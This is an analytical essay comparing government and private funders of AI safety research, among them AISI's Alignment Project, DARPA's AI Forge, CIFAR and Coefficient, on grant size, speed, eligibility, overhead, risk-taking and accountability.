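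The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme works through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One of its calls for Catalyst Projects opened on 3 October 2025 and closed on 14 November, with decisions expected in January. It invited scholars of society, law or culture to study topics such as synthetic content, the governance of AI risks and the effects of complex AI systems in everyday use. Each project could receive up to C$140,000, which might pay for a postdoctoral researcher and little else. Still, most technical calls would not be open to these applicants, and the Institute for Humane Studies offered them only about $5,000.

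### Programmes that mix public and private money

Some of the largest programmes combine public and private support. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in 2025, pools money and computing time from governments, companies and foundations. It supports research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

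The project has sixteen named backers. Six are government bodies or, like CIFAR, run government programmes. Four are companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and six are foundations, funds and investors, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Besides the grant, researchers could get computing time, advice from AISI's specialists and sometimes investment in a commercial product.

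AISI hasn't said how much each funder paid. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, puts OpenAI's share at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which would be a fifth of the total. Her article appeared on the website of a company that sells grant-search software. She also expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, so her figure for OpenAI may also be unreliable.

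The 2026 call on multi-agent safety concerned what happens when many AI systems interact, for example when trading agents from different companies negotiate prices. Schmidt Sciences ran it with Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They offered up to $10 million in total for projects lasting one to two years, with grants in two sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million.

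Having five funders can cause some confusion. Schmidt's application site listed the deadline as 9 August, while Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation listed it as 8 August. The funders planned to choose the winners in the autumn and had announced none by 1 November.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had earlier joined NSF in a similar partnership, a programme on the safety of AI systems that learn, which awarded $10.9 million in one announcement. The foundations could use NSF's reviewers and contracts, and NSF got money for a subject it might otherwise have funded less.

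A joint programme saves applicants from writing the same proposal several times, but it can also leave them with fewer chances of funding. If three funders decide independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of backing a good but unusual proposal, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If they pool their money and make one decision, the chance might be closer to 20 per cent. The pool can afford more grants than any one member, but a proposal that its reviewers misunderstand loses all three funders at once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate budgets avoid this, and a joint programme could copy them by letting each backer fund a few proposals that the pool rejects.

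### Who sets the questions and who picks the winners

AI companies can influence which subjects a government programme studies, even when it makes its decisions independently of them. For AI Forge, the organisers brought together representatives of AI companies (eight, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*), chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that they agreed on 15 research challenges in three areas: making AI systems understandable, keeping them under control, and making them withstand attack.

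It is reasonable to involve companies, because DARPA wants universities to work on problems that industry neglects for lack of immediate commercial use, and companies know which problems those are. But companies could also steer the list towards research they would like someone else to pay for, or away from questions that might embarrass them. University researchers, who will do the work, answered a request for information only after the list had come out. The organisers plan to revise the list every six months, so researchers may have more influence later.

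AI Forge's Governing Council chooses the winners, and AI Forge doesn't name the council's members on its public site. The programme lists thirteen government sponsors, most of them military or intelligence bodies. Reviewers from these organisations will probably prefer work that helps soldiers and analysts use AI safely over work on whether they should use it at all.

AISI sets the Challenge Fund's priority subjects and decides who gets the money, although it welcomes proposals on other subjects. Most private funders also do both. Coefficient's staff, for example, chose the 21 research areas in the 2025 technical call and then chose the grantees. An AISI staff member who helps to write a proposal may also want it to succeed, so AISI needs someone else to judge the final version.

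AISI had an expert advisory board for the Alignment Project, but it doesn't seem to have published how much say each backer had in the final choices. A company that pays a fifth of the cost has obvious influence if it can vote, and even without a vote it may affect which subjects the other backers think worth including, because they will want its money next time. Companies have a more visible part in the multi-agent call, since Google DeepMind helped to write it and builds the kind of agents that the research will study.

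### Speed, eligibility and overhead

Private funders are clearly faster for small grants. BlueDot takes five days on average, which none of the three government programmes can match. For larger sums the difference mostly disappears. A professor who wants $200,000 could get an answer from the Challenge Fund in ten weeks if AISI meets its targets, but might wait three months for Coefficient, five for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and longer for Schmidt. AISI has not published how long applicants actually wait.

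Funders can award a grant quickly but pay it slowly. Suppose a small charity wins £120,000 from the Challenge Fund for a year's work. Under the original rules, it would have had to pay a year's salaries before receiving anything. With monthly payments, it needs to find about £10,000 at a time, plus whatever it spends while AISI checks its claim. A university could easily cover the costs under either arrangement, but a charity with two employees might have to turn down a grant that paid nothing for a year. Foundations more often pay in advance, which makes it easier for new groups to accept a grant but harder for the funder to recover the money if the work never happens.

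People without an institution have few options outside private philanthropy. The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project pay a host organisation. AI Forge contracts only with universities, and CIFAR's call required a faculty post. Among private funders, BlueDot, the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund and Lightcone Commons support individuals, but many others, including Schmidt, do not.

Nationality can also matter. Only US citizens and permanent residents can be the principal investigator or co-lead of an AI Forge project, though a foreign researcher on a work visa can be its technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, has to complete extra forms, provide identity documents and wait for approval before taking part in the pitch. These rules may be justified for military research, but they exclude or delay some of the best candidates in a field with so many foreign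 researchers. The UK's fund accepts institutions from other countries, while BlueDot cannot accept applicants in China or India.

The evidence from these programmes is mixed on whether governments deserve their reputation for paying universities' overhead more generously than private funders. The Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets the host claim overhead in two ways. The host can claim 20 per cent of its labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate its actual overhead and wait for AISI to check the calculation. If a project has direct costs of £100,000, including £80,000 for salaries, the first option adds £16,000. That is 16 per cent of the direct costs, almost the same as the Future of Life Institute's 15 per cent cap.

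AI Forge counts overhead within its $1.5 million limit, so a university that adds 50 per cent to its research costs would have $1 million left for the research. It also plans to provide cloud computing and access to AI models, which would not count towards the limit. For a project that trains or tests large models, this could be worth more than a better overhead rate.

The Alignment Project's cost rules would exclude many grants that private funders like to make. Grantees can't use the money to set up an organisation, train staff, lobby or raise more funds. According to the guidance, projects are expected to last only four to six months. A founder with a plan like those in Coefficient's Project Tailwind would therefore need private funding first, and could apply to AISI once the organisation existed.

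### Whether private funders take more risk

Foundations often claim they can support ideas too unusual for a government committee. The best evidence on this comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy private charity, with similar scientists who relied mainly on the government-funded US National Institutes of Health.

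HHMI chooses people and lets them decide what to study. At the time of the study, an appointment lasted five years, the first review was fairly lenient, and anyone who lost the appointment received about two more years of funding while they looked for other money. A standard NIH grant paid for a particular project for three to five years. A scientist whose project failed would have trouble renewing the grant, so she had good reason to propose work she was already confident would succeed.

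The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. Because the groups differed, they used each person's record to estimate how likely HHMI would have been to appoint them, and gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices. They then compared how much each group's output changed over time. For example, if HHMI's scientists had gone from four papers a year to seven, and similar scientists from four to five, the researchers would have credited the appointment with two extra papers a year instead of three.

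By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI's scientists also moved further from their earlier subjects, judging by their papers' keywords. They had more failures too, with a 35 per cent rise in the number of papers that attracted fewer citations, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's least cited earlier work.

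Azoulay and his colleagues take the extra failures as a sign that HHMI's scientists chose riskier research. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if total output rose by 39 per cent and failures by 35 per cent, a paper was no more likely to fail than before. The extra failures still count against the idea that HHMI had simply picked people who were about to succeed at everything. But there is better evidence that the scientists tried new things, in their change of subjects, and that doing so worked, in the doubling of top papers.

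HHMI's reviewers read the applications and may still have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, a judgement the researchers couldn't reproduce. The appointment also combined extra money, a long term, freedom to change direction and a forgiving review, and the study can't separate their effects. All the scientists were already outstanding, so the results offer a funder little guidance on beginners. The study measured highly cited papers in biology, not reductions in catastrophic risk.

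The study doesn't really compare private money with public money, which is the largest problem with using it to defend private funders. Many of the comparison scientists had won their early awards from private foundations, including the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. The groups differed in the terms of their support, which either kind of funder can set. A government could offer lenient five-year funding, for example, even where a foundation demands results in six months.

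By that standard, few private funders of AI safety resemble HHMI. Open Philanthropy's known grants for robust unlearning paid for two-year projects on a subject from its own list, and Schmidt's multi-agent grants last one to two years. Coefficient's three years of general support for BlueDot and Redwood's grant of more than $70 million over two years are closer to HHMI's model, but both went to established organisations. An independent researcher usually gets a year or less before having to apply again, as Joe Collman did with the Long-Term Future Fund, which was patient with him but hadn't promised to be.

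AI Forge is even further from HHMI's model. DARPA's programme manager describes the research it wants as "high-risk, high-reward", but a team that must demonstrate results after 12 months will be tempted to choose something it can finish. DARPA could answer that short projects let it try many ideas and drop the failures early. Whether this works depends on how the Governing Council treats a team whose demonstration fails. If that team can win funding again with a better idea, the programme could tolerate quite a lot of risk despite the short grants.

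Private funders do have an advantage, because more people can each approve a grant. A Manifund regrantor or a Speculator can back an idea that everyone else dislikes, and nothing in the three government programmes works that way. This makes it more likely that someone will fund an odd proposal, but it doesn't give the researcher what HHMI provided, which was time to fail once she had the money.

### Public accountability

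Citizens who think a government has spent research money badly can complain to a legislator, and auditors can examine the accounts. In Britain, citizens can also request documents from AISI's department under freedom of information law. Nobody has a comparable right to question Coefficient or Jaan Tallinn about a grant unless the grant breaks the law.

How much a funder discloses depends as much on the organisation as on whether it is public or private. AISI named all 20 winners of its first scheme and answers applicants' questions in a public document, so those with contacts at the institute don't get better advice. But ARIA, also a public body, is exempt from Britain's freedom of information law because Parliament wanted it to work quickly. Among private funders, Manifund publishes every grant, while Coefficient's database omits the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has announced.

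Private funders and government programmes usually don't explain why they rejected an applicant. Government programmes publish more of their rules before the competition, including what a budget can contain and who may lead a project, which helps applicants prepare. The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish more about the reasons for its decisions afterwards, so outsiders could better judge whether it had chosen well.

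Accountability also makes officials cautious, because one who funds a strange project that fails may have to explain it to a parliamentary committee. Tallinn does not have to justify such a grant to anyone else, although the dispute over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round suggests that private funders also worry about their reputations.

### Dependence on one donor or one government

If Coefficient had halved its giving in 2025, the private total would have fallen by about $205 million, or 36 per cent. Government programmes couldn't have filled the gap. The Alignment Project's first round (about $36 million), the Challenge Fund (about $7 million) and AI Forge ($40 million) add up to about $83 million. That money is spread over more than one year, and companies and foundations paid for part of it. Governments also fund some AI safety research through ordinary science grants, which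 these figures leave out, but those grants usually go to universities and would be little help to a small charity that had lost its main donor.

Relying on one government carries different risks. AI Forge has thirteen sponsors, but all of them belong to the US government, so they provide much less protection than thirteen separate funders would. A new administration could change the programme's aims or end it. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its latest funding calls put more weight on misuse and attacks. If a researcher studies bias in hiring software, her subject might no longer fit, even though her work is as good as before.

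The Alignment Project attracted sixteen backers and funded over 60 teams, yet AISI does not expect to repeat it in 2026. Its short projects will have ended by then, and the teams will need other funding. AISI plans further grants for academics, but teams outside universities will probably have to turn to private funders.

Private giving in this field rises and falls with the wealth and opinions of a few technology investors, while government programmes depend on elections and spending reviews. A research group with money from both is therefore less likely to lose all of it in the same year. However, it has to write two sets of reports, and its private donors may want it to criticise the government that provides the rest of its funding.
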